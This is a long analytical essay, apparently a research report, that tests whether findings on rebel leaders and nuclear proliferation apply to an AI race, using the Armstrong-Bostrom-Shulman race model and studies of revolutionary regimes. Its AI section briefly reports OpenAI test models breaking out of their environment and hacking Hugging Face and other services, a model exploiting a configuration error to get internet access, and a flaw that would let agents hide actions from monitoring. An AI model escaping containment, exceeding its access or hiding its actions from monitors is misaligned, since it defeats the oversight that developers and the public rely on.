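Findings can also change when researchers redraw a category. Many earlier studies found that a country's type of regime had little or no effect on whether it sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, argued that this was because those studies grouped all dictatorships together when comparing them with democracies. They separated out personalist dictatorships, in which one person dominates the government, army and party, and no institution can check or punish that person.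 These regimes were substantially more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons.

Their result also suggests another explanation for the rebel finding, since some former rebels become personalist dictators. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore controlled for personalist rule, and the rebel coefficient fell only slightly, from 2.089 to 1.980.

Montgomery and Sagan (2009) had already criticised the field in general before the rebel study, in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*. They argued that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold with different dates. They also criticised poor measures of important concepts and warned against hasty use of such statistics in policy.

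Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables reported as significant in earlier studies. He used three methods. The first reran the analysis with many combinations of control variables to see which results depended on a particular combination. The second fitted a model to some of the cases and checked how well it predicted the rest. The third used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits the data to find patterns. Only a minority of the variables explained existing patterns well, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concluded that the findings are more tentative than scholars usually realise.

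In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, their response to Bell, Solingen and Malnight (2023) mostly agreed with the argument but thought experts already knew it. They added that models without interaction terms produce average effects that are "relatively useless", particularly when conditions change over time. Solingen has her own theory that governments seeking integration with the world economy avoid nuclear weapons. She tested it mainly through case studies, so she is not a neutral judge of statistical work, but the objection is sound. The rebel finding is hard to apply to the United States or China because it is an average that hides large differences between states.

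The shortage of cases is the most serious problem. The nuclear study has thousands of leader-years, but consecutive years under one leader are far from independent. To test for new programmes, Fuhrmann and Horowitz drop the years in which a leader merely continued one, which reduces the sample from 6,949 observations to 6,751. This removes 198 of the 214 observations of pursuit and leaves only 16 starts, which the model uses 13 variables to explain. An old rule of thumb for this kind of regression is to have about ten events per variable. Statisticians dispute the exact number, but 16 starts is very few for 13 variables.

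Fuhrmann and Horowitz knew about many of these difficulties and responded by rerunning the analysis in different ways. The table shows their main checks. Its last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Version of the analysis | Observations | A rebel past multiplies the odds by | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 6,949 | 8 | 3 to 23 |
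| Country fixed effects | 621 | 10 | 4 to 29 |
| Matching on similar states | 4,062 | 12 | 3 to 50 |
| New programmes only | 6,751 | 10 | 3 to 38 |
| One observation per leader | 1,175 | 4 | 1.2 to 15 |
| Controlling for personalist rule | 6,671 | 7 | 3 to 20 |
| Leaders who took office by regular means | 5,234 | 6 | 2 to 18 |

A rebel past raises the odds in every version, and no interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. The interval comes closest to 1 in the version with one observation per leader. That version is arguably the fairest, because it stops leaders with long programmes, such as Qaddafi, from being counted dozens of times.

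Other checks address Montgomery and Sagan's complaint about dates. The result holds with two alternative datasets of nuclear programmes. The relationship gets stronger when the analysis includes several doubtful cases under former rebels that the main dataset leaves out, including Nasser's Egypt and Hafez al-Assad's Syria. The result also does not depend on France and Yugoslavia.

These checks make it unlikely that the correlation is an accident of coding or due to one unusual country. They do less to address Bell's main concern, which was prediction. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that, given one leader-year with a bomb programme and one without, their model assigns the higher probability to the one with the programme 97 percent of the time. But they calculated that score on the same leader-years they used to fit the model, so the model could still predict new cases badly.

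Independent tests of the rebel study's findings are scarce. Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues (2024) describe that study as the only earlier work to examine systematically how leaders' backgrounds affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction, in *Who Pursues the Bomb?*, a discussion paper from Osaka University. They studied a different trait, education abroad, and included rebel experience only as a control. Their data cover 1945 to 2000 and exclude the United States, Britain and France. The paper therefore provides no new evidence about powerful democracies or about this century.

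Its findings are still relevant. Leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but less likely to pursue chemical and biological ones. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that these leaders saw the advantages of a nuclear arsenal first-hand and also absorbed a strong Western taboo against chemical and biological weapons. If that is right, the same experience can push a leader towards one dangerous technology and away from another.

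However, the paper also finds that leaders who had studied anywhere in the West, including in nuclear powers, were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The estimated effect of a foreign education therefore changes direction when the coder widens the group of host countries.

### Traits that do vary among today's leaders

A trait on which Trump, Xi and Modi differ would be more useful for comparing them. Military service is one candidate, because leaders who served without seeing combat are about as prone to disputes as former rebels. Horowitz and Stam argue that such leaders are familiar with military force and comfortable using it, but have not seen first-hand the harm it does. George W. Bush, who served in the National Guard, is one of their examples.

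Trump and Modi never served in the military. Xi is a borderline case, because he worked as a secretary in the office of China's Central Military Commission from 1979 to 1982, and his official biography describes him as an officer on active service. A coder who counts this as military service would place him in one of the most dispute-prone groups without considering rebellion. But three years of office work is a weak basis for predicting what he will do, since he has now governed China for more than a decade.

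Leaders also differ in business experience, and Trump had a long business career. In a 2020 article on military spending in NATO, Fuhrmann found that leaders with business experience were more inclined to let allies carry the cost of common defence. This doesn't show that such leaders take greater risks. Matsuura and colleagues list business experience among the traits that researchers have yet to test for a link to the pursuit of weapons of mass destruction.

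## Is racing to build advanced AI the kind of risk these studies measured?

Racing to build advanced AI is mostly not the kind of risk these studies measured. A national leader chooses to start a dispute or a bomb programme, and the country usually suffers the consequences early. In the United States, companies build and sell frontier AI, and they would continue even if the president did nothing. A few AI decisions resemble those in the rebel studies, especially the decision to attack a rival's AI programme. But the central decision in an AI race, how much safety to give up for speed, resembles them least.

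### Who decides?

Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that made a sustained effort to build nuclear weapons without its leader's backing. Scientists sometimes did preliminary work on their own authority. In 1969, for example, members of India's Atomic Energy Commission decided to build a small reactor without asking Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. But leaders decided whether to build a bomb, so it made sense to look for the causes of that decision in their lives.

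The events of 2026 show that frontier AI in the United States works differently. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

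In September OpenAI paused again, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Both times, the company itself announced the pause and decided when its defences were good enough to restart. It also writes its own safety rules, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes it revising the main document that contains them.

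Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down to give safety work time to catch up with what the models could do. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express details in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, promised to do the same.

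Trump rejected a slowdown, answering that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Any company could still pause on its own, but Amodei thinks that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need the government's support. If he is right, a president can block an industry-wide slowdown by withholding that support.

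On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Officials and the companies met again on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments concern how companies monitor their models and leave the speed of development to the companies.

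### Secrecy, punishment and the timing of costs

A bomb programme gives a leader unusual freedom, even in a democracy, because it is among the most secretive things a government does. Frontier AI is much more public. Companies advertise their models, and 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July about the pace of development. The companies do keep secrets. OpenAI waited three weeks to disclose that it had resumed training, and outside evaluators found a flaw that its AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. But a company's secrets don't free a president from public scrutiny the way a secret government programme can.

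The likely punishments also differ. A government that seeks the bomb risks sanctions, diplomatic isolation and even air strikes, like those on nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. An American AI company has more to fear from regulators, courts, customers and Congress at home. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of Trump's AI task force, said of companies whose AI hacks websites, "you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

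A president who lets the companies race may also suffer politically. Early counts in the November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects them to start investigations. Some members already want to stop the race. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Someone who once risked death to overthrow a government may fear foreign bombers less than other leaders do, but it is harder to see why they would also fear a congressional investigation less.

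Another difference is that a government pays for a bomb for years before it has one, while an AI company can sell each model as it goes. The worst possible harms from AI are uncertain, would come later and would fall mostly on other people, whereas caution costs the company money now. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing while its chief executive called for slower progress. A leader who cares mainly about the next few years therefore has a reason to avoid a bomb programme and a reason to let AI companies race, whatever their attitude to risk.

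Sales also change what happens when a leader does nothing. Nuclear weapons bring in no revenue, so a programme exists only if a government starts one, and most leaders who score zero in the nuclear data simply left things alone. If an American president leaves AI alone, the result is a race. Slowing it would require the president to act, and might take boldness because the industry is very profitable.

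Slowing down may be more like giving up nuclear weapons than declining to seek them, because the United States already has frontier AI. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their Soviet weapons. Fuhrmann and Horowitz expect that former rebels would have been more inclined to keep the weapons, but these three cases cannot test that prediction because none of the countries' first leaders had a rebel past.

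### Which AI decisions come closest?

"Racing" covers several decisions, and some are much more like those in the studies of rebel leaders than others. The table ranks five of them from most to least similar. The order is a judgement based on who decides, how secretly, and whether the decision threatens another state.

| Rank | AI decision | Who decides in the United States | Nearest decision in the rebel studies | Main difference |
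|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attacking or sabotaging a rival's AI programme | The president | Starting a dispute | Sabotage may stay hidden |
| 2 | Using AI in nuclear command | The president and senior officers | Seeking the bomb | The state already has the bomb |
| 3 | Deploying AI in the armed forces | Mostly defence officials | Seeking the bomb | Many small decisions instead of one |
| 4 | Funding computing power | Mostly companies | Paying for a bomb programme | The investment can earn money |
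| 5 | Loosening safety rules | Companies, regulators and Congress | None | Often a decision not to act |

Bombing a rival's data centre would count as a militarized interstate dispute, so the findings on disputes would apply to it directly. They would still be a poor guide to any single decision. Israel carried out both of the air strikes on nuclear facilities mentioned above. Menachem Begin, who ordered the strike on Iraq, had led an armed revolt against British rule in Palestine, but Ehud Olmert, who was prime minister during the strike on Syria, had no such past. The findings apply less directly to cyber sabotage, which would probably not be recorded as a dispute if it was hidden and involved no military force.

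Using AI in nuclear command is also a decision for the highest level of government, and a mistake could be catastrophic. But a leader might choose it out of caution. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which was meant to make retaliation possible even if a first strike killed the country's leaders. Fear of a surprise attack explains such a system at least as well as a taste for risk does.

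Most military uses of AI, such as analysing images or planning supplies, involve ordinary purchases that national leaders never decide on. Sending autonomous weapons into another country's territory would be a dispute, but so would sending older weapons.

American companies pay for their own data centres, but a government in India, France or the United Arab Emirates may have to decide whether the country will have a large computing cluster at all. That decision is more political and closer to starting a nuclear weapons programme, particularly if the alternative is to rely on American companies.

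Safety rules, last in the table, matter most to people who worry about an AI race. No study measured how carefully former rebels regulated a domestic industry. A prediction that they would set weak safety rules therefore depends entirely on the unproven idea that they have a general taste for risk.

### Would the wish for independence carry over?

The wish for national independence applies to AI better than the other proposed explanations do. A country that relies on American AI models is in a similar position to Japan under the American nuclear guarantee, since another government could withdraw what it depends on. A leader who distrusts such guarantees may want domestic models and computing power. That leader could still accept foreign help. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that former rebels may join alliances as insurance without letting the alliances affect their nuclear policy, as France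 did. Similarly, a former rebel might buy American chips to train a national model.

But a country can be independent in AI without being first. It needs a model that foreigners can't switch off, and an older or weaker one might be enough. A leader who wants independence may spend heavily on AI and still have no reason to cut safety work to beat a rival. This motive is also of little use for comparing American presidents, because the United States already has its own frontier AI.

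### Can cautious leaders race as hard as bold ones?

A simple model shows why risk acceptance, the explanation people usually have in mind when they apply the rebel findings to AI, may not predict racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined $n$ teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

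Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth $se$ to it, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

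$$\frac{\varepsilon s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and $\mu = 0.5$, an enmity of 1 leads both to choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. The chance falls to 50 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and to zero at 0.25, where both teams choose complete safety.

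The model has no separate term for a leader's attitude to risk. To add one, suppose a leader rates a rival's success on a scale from 0 (as bad as a disaster) to 1 (as good as winning). A risk-neutral leader uses this rating unchanged. A cautious leader uses its square root, which makes a middling outcome look better compared with a gamble. A bold leader uses its square, which makes a middling outcome look worse. Enmity is 1 minus the result. The table shows what happens when two leaders of the same kind compete, again with $\mu = 0.5$.

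| Two leaders who are | Rating of a rival's success | Enmity | Safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Risk-neutral | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Bold | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 73% |
| Cautious and very afraid of losing | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 72% |

Boldness makes the race more dangerous when leaders agree about how bad losing would be. But two cautious leaders who think losing would be almost as bad as a disaster race nearly as hard as two bold leaders, so their safety levels alone would not reveal which pair was more willing to take risks.

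The number of competitors can matter more than how cautious their leaders are. If five teams with cautious leaders compete instead of two, and they still rate a rival's success at 0.25, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent, which is higher than in the race between the two bold leaders.

In the two-team race with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster also rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team knows its own capability and its rival's. The leading team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Published test scores give companies and governments some of this information, and the best American models score only slightly higher than the best Chinese ones.

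The model also bears on the idea that past success makes former rebels overconfident. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think such leaders overestimate their ability to build a bomb and underestimate the cost. In an AI race, these two mistakes could have opposite effects. Teams that know only their own capability $x$ choose a safety level of $x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1. With two teams ($n = 2$) and an enmity of 1 ($e = 1$), that is half of $x$. A team with a capability of 0.2 that believes it has 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1, because it expects to win without taking as many risks.

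Underestimating the danger has the opposite effect. The two cautious leaders in the first row of the table would normally choose a safety level of 0.5. If both believed that any team's AI was only half as likely to cause a disaster as it really was, the same trade-off would lead them to take no precautions. A rebel past would make an AI race more dangerous only if it led leaders to make this particular mistake, which the nuclear studies did not measure separately.

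This model describes a simplified race with one winner, in which the teams cannot negotiate and all feel the same enmity, so it cannot predict what any government will do. But it shows that racing is poor evidence of a taste for risk, because fear of losing can also lead a team to race.

Some people calling for a slowdown reason much like the cautious leaders in the model. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, but he opposed a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is not cautious enough. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States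 resume development, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing. Both men could support continued development without enjoying risk, as long as they thought losing would be worse.

The employees' open letter makes a similar point about companies and countries. The text, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways to slow everyone down together. In the model's terms, they wanted to change the conditions of the race, which would help whether the leaders were bold or cautious.

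### What if governments take control?

Frontier AI would be more comparable to nuclear weapons if governments took it over for security reasons, and there are signs of movement in that direction. The head of American intelligence now leads Trump's AI task force, which is considering whether to make companies report incidents and must submit its recommendations by about the start of February 2027. The White House is also considering whether to make the September accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. In November the Justice Department set up a unit to protect American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters.

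Security experts are also making plans. A strategy for the US government by the research organisation RAND, summarised in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), recommends overhauling the country's security institutions for AI and building tools to track the most advanced systems at home and abroad. A serious attack or accident could speed all of this up.

That path would end in a secret state project that answers to the president and that a rival might consider bombing. Decisions about such a project would look a lot like the ones Mao and de Gaulle made. The leader's personality would matter more, because fewer people could object or even know what was happening.

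So far, though, the American government is supervising the companies more than replacing them. Clayton says he wants the government informed but is "not holding people back" from new developments. Supervision also doesn't have to favour speed, because a government that can make companies report accidents is better placed to make them stop development.

Even a complete takeover would fix only part of the analogy. The leader would then make the decision in secret. But almost any government with the means would still want AI, whoever led it, because AI would be useful for business, science and war.

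## Does a revolutionary state stay prone to risk after its founders are gone?

A revolutionary state can stay prone to risk after its founders are gone, mainly because they leave behind foreign enemies, a strong army and few checks on whoever rules next. There is little evidence that the founders' own appetite for risk passes to their successors.

Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un both govern states that other people founded. If those states took risks early on mainly because of their founders' character, later leaders should on average behave like leaders elsewhere. If the cause lies in the state itself, later leaders may behave much as the founders did.

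### What can a successor inherit?

If former rebels take more risks because only risk-takers rebel, this selection effect should end with the founding generation, since leaders who rise by another route have not been selected in the same way. In a settled one-party state, future leaders usually spend decades pleasing superiors and avoiding blame. In a ruling family, they inherit the job. Risk-takers can still reach power by either route, but neither favours them as rebellion does.

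Any effect of the founders' experience should also mostly end when they are gone. Mao's confidence came from winning a war against the odds, and his successors can only learn about that war second-hand. Successors also have formative experiences of their own. Nikita Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, who between them led the Soviet Union for most of the three decades after Stalin, both served as political officers in the Second World War, which could have taught them how destructive a great war is.

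Official ideology can last much longer, because a party can teach it. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), Levitsky and Way attribute much of the founders' boldness to ideology. The opening chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, points out that new revolutionary governments are usually weak, yet they seize foreign companies, attack established religions or support revolts abroad. A more pragmatic government in the same position would look for allies and investors. The Bolsheviks, for example, repudiated Russia's foreign debts even though they had taken power with almost no forces outside the major cities.

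Levitsky and Way draw on the political scientist Stephen Hanson, who argued that committed ideologues feel sure of winning in the long run and so accept heavy losses on the way. A successor who sincerely believed the doctrine could therefore take similar risks without a gambler's temperament. But someone sure of eventual victory can also choose to wait. Successors can also revise the doctrine, as Khrushchev did in 1956 when he abandoned the Soviet teaching that war with the capitalist states was inevitable.

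Even under its founders, ideology alone did not determine how much risk a revolutionary state took. Levitsky and Way think that unusually strong-willed leaders, such as Castro and Khomeini, pushed through radical policies that their governments might otherwise have avoided. In Vietnam, the party leader Le Duan wanted to pursue revolution in the South almost regardless of the consequences, while more cautious colleagues wanted to develop the North first. Le Duan won, which led to war with the United States. His opponents belonged to the same party and held the same beliefs, so a different leader might have made the safer choice.

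A successor inherits foreign enemies and armed forces more reliably. The American embargo on Cuba outlasted Fidel Castro. His government had also expanded the army from 5,000 to 300,000 under the threat of an American-backed invasion, which would give whoever governed Cuba next options that a small Caribbean state normally lacks. A successor can also inherit a weapons programme, along with the scientists and officers whose careers depend on it.

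Finally, a successor may inherit a system in which nobody can refuse the leader, so he is as free to act as the founder was, even if he doesn't share the founder's character.

### Does the danger come from the revolution or from one-man rule?

Weak checks on the ruler are the best-studied of these inheritances. Colgan and Weeks analysed conflict between 1946 and 2000, looking at the ten years after a revolution. Earlier researchers had mostly explained post-revolutionary wars by the international system, including other states' responses to a revolution. Colgan and Weeks argued that the form of government that follows also matters, because revolutions often end in a personalist dictatorship, which gives an aggressive, risk-tolerant leader a secure hold on power.

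They measured personalist rule with eight questions about each regime. These include whether access to high office depends on the leader's personal favour, whether the politburo or its equivalent merely approves the leader's decisions, and whether the leader personally controls the security forces. A regime with more yes answers is rated as more personalist.

Because the questions concern the leader's position and do not depend on how he came to power, researchers can also ask them about successors who never rebelled, such as Xi.

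In Colgan and Weeks's worked example, a state without a recent revolution has a 4.8 percent chance of starting a militarized interstate dispute in a given year. The chance is 8.2 percent after a revolution that does not lead to personalist rule, and about 13.4 percent, or 2.8 times the original figure, after one that does. Of the full increase of 8.6 percentage points, 5.2 occur only with personalist rule.

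Colgan and Weeks also found that personalist regimes began 71 percent of the disputes that post-revolutionary states started. This is partly because such regimes were common. If the rates in the example applied to every post-revolutionary state, about 60 percent of the cases would have to be personalist to produce that share. The rates are therefore better evidence than the 71 percent.

Colgan and Weeks compared founders who had few checks on them with founders who had more. They did not test whether a successor with the same powers as a founder is also prone to risk. Their measure stops with the founding generation, so it includes Stalin but not Khrushchev. A ten-year window would also exclude most successors, since revolutionary leaders tend to stay in office for a long time.

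The founders' character may also explain part of the difference between those two groups. A leader willing to start wars may also be the kind who purges his colleagues and takes control of the police. The 13.4 percent would then partly reflect who becomes a personalist dictator, and someone who inherited the office would be less dangerous than the figure suggests.

A better test would compare successors in revolutionary regimes who have strong personal control with those who don't, and would include personalist rulers in countries that never had a revolution. Way and Weeks's finding on nuclear weapons suggests that personalist rule matters outside revolutionary states too. If so, a successor with few checks on him might take risks for the same reason as any other dictator, and the revolution would matter only because it helped create his position.

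Personalist rule might also make a state less predictable instead of consistently more aggressive. When nobody can stop the leader, policy depends more on what he wants, and a cautious dictator faces as little opposition as a bold one. The average effect in the study comes from founders, many of whom wanted to change the world by force, whereas an heir may mainly want to keep what he has.

Colgan and Lucas measured the separate effects of the upheaval and the new leader on economic growth, sanctions and alliances. They argued that the upheaval creates uncertainty at home and abroad, while the new leader is often more willing to challenge the status quo and has publicly promised a lasting change of policy.

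Colgan and Lucas found that the upheaval of a revolution reduced growth for a short time, while the revolutionary leader had a long-term effect on whether other countries imposed sanctions. Both changed the state's alliances. The sanctions result suggests that a revolutionary leader can keep causing friction long after the fighting stops. It gives no direct reason to expect the friction to continue under the next leader, because Colgan and Lucas link the effect to the revolutionary leader's own administration.

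Their outcomes are also indirect measures of risk-taking. Foreign governments decide whether to impose sanctions, so a revolutionary state might be sanctioned for what its leader did or because others disliked its politics. Colgan and Lucas did not study disputes in that article, so it cannot show whether the upheaval or the leader does more to cause them.

### Bomb programmes after the rebels left

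Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list of the 41 leaders who pursued nuclear weapons provides some evidence about successors. Twelve had no rebel past, and eight of these twelve led countries where a former rebel had begun the pursuit. The eight were João Figueiredo, José Sarney and Fernando Collor de Mello in Brazil, Indira and Rajiv Gandhi in India, Mohammad Khatami in Iran, Kim Jong-il in North Korea and P. W. Botha in South Africa. The other four were Roosevelt, Churchill, Clement Attlee and Bhutto.

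In Brazil, the former rebel Ernesto Geisel led the programme for its first four years, from 1975 to 1979. Three leaders without a rebel past then kept it going until 1990. Brazil's president in 1985 had taken over a project that was already ten years old, so the fact that it continued under him doesn't show that he had an unusual taste for risk.

The table separates leaders who were in office when a programme began from those who took one over, for every country on the list except France and Yugoslavia. It lists Indira Gandhi's revival of the Indian programme in 1972 as a new start.

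| Leader's background | In office when a programme began | Took over a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Former rebel | 11 | 4 |
| No rebel past | 4 | 8 |

Former rebels were in power when most programmes began, but most of the leaders who inherited one had no rebel past. This fits the idea that starting a programme takes more boldness than continuing it. By the time a successor takes office, the government has spent much of the money and may have suffered much of the diplomatic damage. Stopping would waste that investment and could anger the military, so even a cautious leader might carry on.

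The numbers are small, however, and including France and Yugoslavia makes the gap much narrower. With those two countries, former rebels were in office at the start of 14 of 18 programmes and made up 15 of the 23 leaders who inherited one. The gap narrows because both countries replaced one former rebel with another several times.

A successor can also stop pursuing nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi inherited India's programme in 1966, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz record no pursuit from 1967 until 1972. Collor's government ended Brazil's programme in the year he took office. Former rebels sometimes stopped too. Park Chung Hee stopped in 1975, although he ruled South Korea for another four years, and Tito stopped in 1962, with almost two decades left in power.

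Pakistan was already seeking the bomb when Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, a former rebel, seized power from Bhutto in a coup. Zia continued the programme, but his background cannot explain why it began, just as Figueiredo's cannot explain why Brazil's did.

The list understates how long programmes last, because states drop out of the main data once they have built a bomb. Botha is listed only for 1978, although he led South Africa until 1989 and it built a small arsenal in that time. A weapons programme is therefore one of the more durable things a leader can leave to a successor, but its survival is weak evidence that the successor shares the leader's attitude to risk.

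### Why do revolutionary regimes last?

Dictatorships that begin in revolution survive much longer than others. *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. According to a summary by Inkstick Media, revolutionary ones lasted nearly 40 years on average and the rest about 15. After controls for economic growth, wealth, population, and oil and gas production, revolutionary regimes were 74 percent less likely to fall in any given year than other authoritarian regimes.

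Levitsky and Way count an event as a revolution only if a mass movement from outside the state carries it out by violence and it transforms both the state and society. They find only twenty regimes since 1900 that came from such revolutions, including China, the Soviet Union, Cuba, Vietnam and Iran. They exclude North Korea, where Soviet forces installed the first government.

Their explanation starts with the founders' recklessness. Radical policies provoke enemies at home and abroad, and a civil or foreign war often follows, as it did after seventeen of the twenty revolutions. The war destroys some regimes. In those that survive, it has three lasting effects:

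- Members of the elite stick together, because defecting looks like treason while enemies threaten the regime.
- The government builds a large and loyal army and police force, often from scratch, and former revolutionary fighters command it.
- Rival parties, landowners, churches and other independent groups lose the power to organise opposition.

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way said that Lenin, Stalin and Mao lashed out at the capitalist world, and that the armed opposition this created made their regimes more durable.

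This theory is about regime survival, and a regime can last a long time without taking risks abroad. The founders' early recklessness might even make their successors more cautious, because the successors have a strong state to lose, while the founders had often started with very little.

But durability could also encourage risk-taking. A leader usually has to worry that a failed war will lead to a coup or an uprising. Both are less likely in a revolutionary regime, so its leader can survive mistakes that would bring down other leaders. Stalin purged 90 percent of his top military officers in 1937–38 without facing a challenge from the army. The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. As with oil in Colgan's study, this protection matters only if the leader wants to do something dangerous.

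A united elite could also restrain a leader or obey him. Levitsky and Way treat the purges under Stalin and Mao as evidence of unity, because the victims' colleagues stayed loyal despite them. That kind of unity helps the regime survive but does little to prevent a ruler's bad decisions.

One statistic suggests that revolutionary regimes do not usually stay under personalist, or one-man, rule. In the appendix to their article, Lachapelle and colleagues report that revolutionary origin has a correlation of 0.345 with party rule and −0.155 with personalist rule, on a scale from −1 to 1. Over their whole lives, then, revolutionary regimes were slightly less likely than other dictatorships to be personalist.

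This appears to contradict Colgan and Weeks, who found that revolutions frequently lead to personalist dictatorship. But the researchers defined revolution differently and studied different periods. Colgan's list of revolutionary leaders includes Qaddafi, who took power in a military coup, while Levitsky and Way exclude coups. Colgan and Weeks concentrated on the first decade after a revolution, while Lachapelle and colleagues counted regimes for as long as they lasted. Both results could be correct if founders often rule alone and their successors more often rule through a party. Nobody has tested that explanation with a single definition of revolution.

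The theory gives some reason to expect such a change. The founders of these regimes had often commanded guerrilla forces, and their generals were old comrades who respected them for it. A successor who rose through party offices lacks that standing. He may have to share power with other senior officials, or spend years putting his own people in charge of the army and police. As the veterans retire, the elite also loses its shared memory of fighting for survival, which had made members reluctant to turn on one another.

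Another problem is that anyone who studies revolutionary states decades later sees only the survivors, which weren't necessarily more careful than those that fell. Four of the twenty regimes soon lost wars that their own radicalism had helped to provoke: Finland in 1918, Hungary in 1919, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge and Afghanistan under the Taliban in 2001. Levitsky and Way suspect that these four fell because they were small and exposed, while Russia, China and Iran were large enough to survive similar behaviour.

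Levitsky and Way also note that revolutionary governments are nearly twice as likely as others to be involved in war. This figure includes wars that other states started, such as the one that began in 1980 when Iraq invaded Iran because Saddam Hussein saw the new Islamic government as a threat. Some of the difference therefore reflects how often revolutionary governments are attacked, rather than how willing they are to go to war.

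### Could foreign threats explain the pattern?

In *Revolution and War* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Walt argued that revolutions make war more likely because they make it hard for states to judge one another's strength and intentions. His explanation doesn't assume that revolutionaries have unusual personalities. The new government expects foreign powers to attack it and hopes that its revolution will spread. Foreign governments fear that spread, and exiles tell them that the new regime will collapse under pressure. Each side therefore feels threatened and believes that it could win quickly.

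On this account, most of the danger should fade over some years as both sides learn that the revolution will neither spread across the region nor collapse when first attacked. Relations could improve while the original leader was still in office, so a fall in conflict after his death would not prove that his character had caused the earlier conflict.

Walt's explanation is compatible with much of Colgan and Weeks's evidence. They found that states were more likely to start disputes after a revolution even without personalist rule, and mutual fear could account for some of that increase. Mutual fear is a weaker explanation for the additional increase under personalist dictators, unless foreign governments also find such regimes more frightening.

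But conflicts can outlast the original misunderstandings. Vietnam fought France and then the United States for three decades, and Levitsky and Way report that Cuba's leaders still had a "siege mentality" in the early 2000s. By then the opposing sides knew each other well and had real grievances.

The enemies that a revolution's founders leave to their successors are probably the inheritance that matters most for an AI race, because fear of losing can make even cautious leaders cut back on safety. A successor who inherits those enemies has a reason to race whatever his own attitude to risk, but so does the enemy, even if it never had a revolution.

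### The Soviet Union after Stalin

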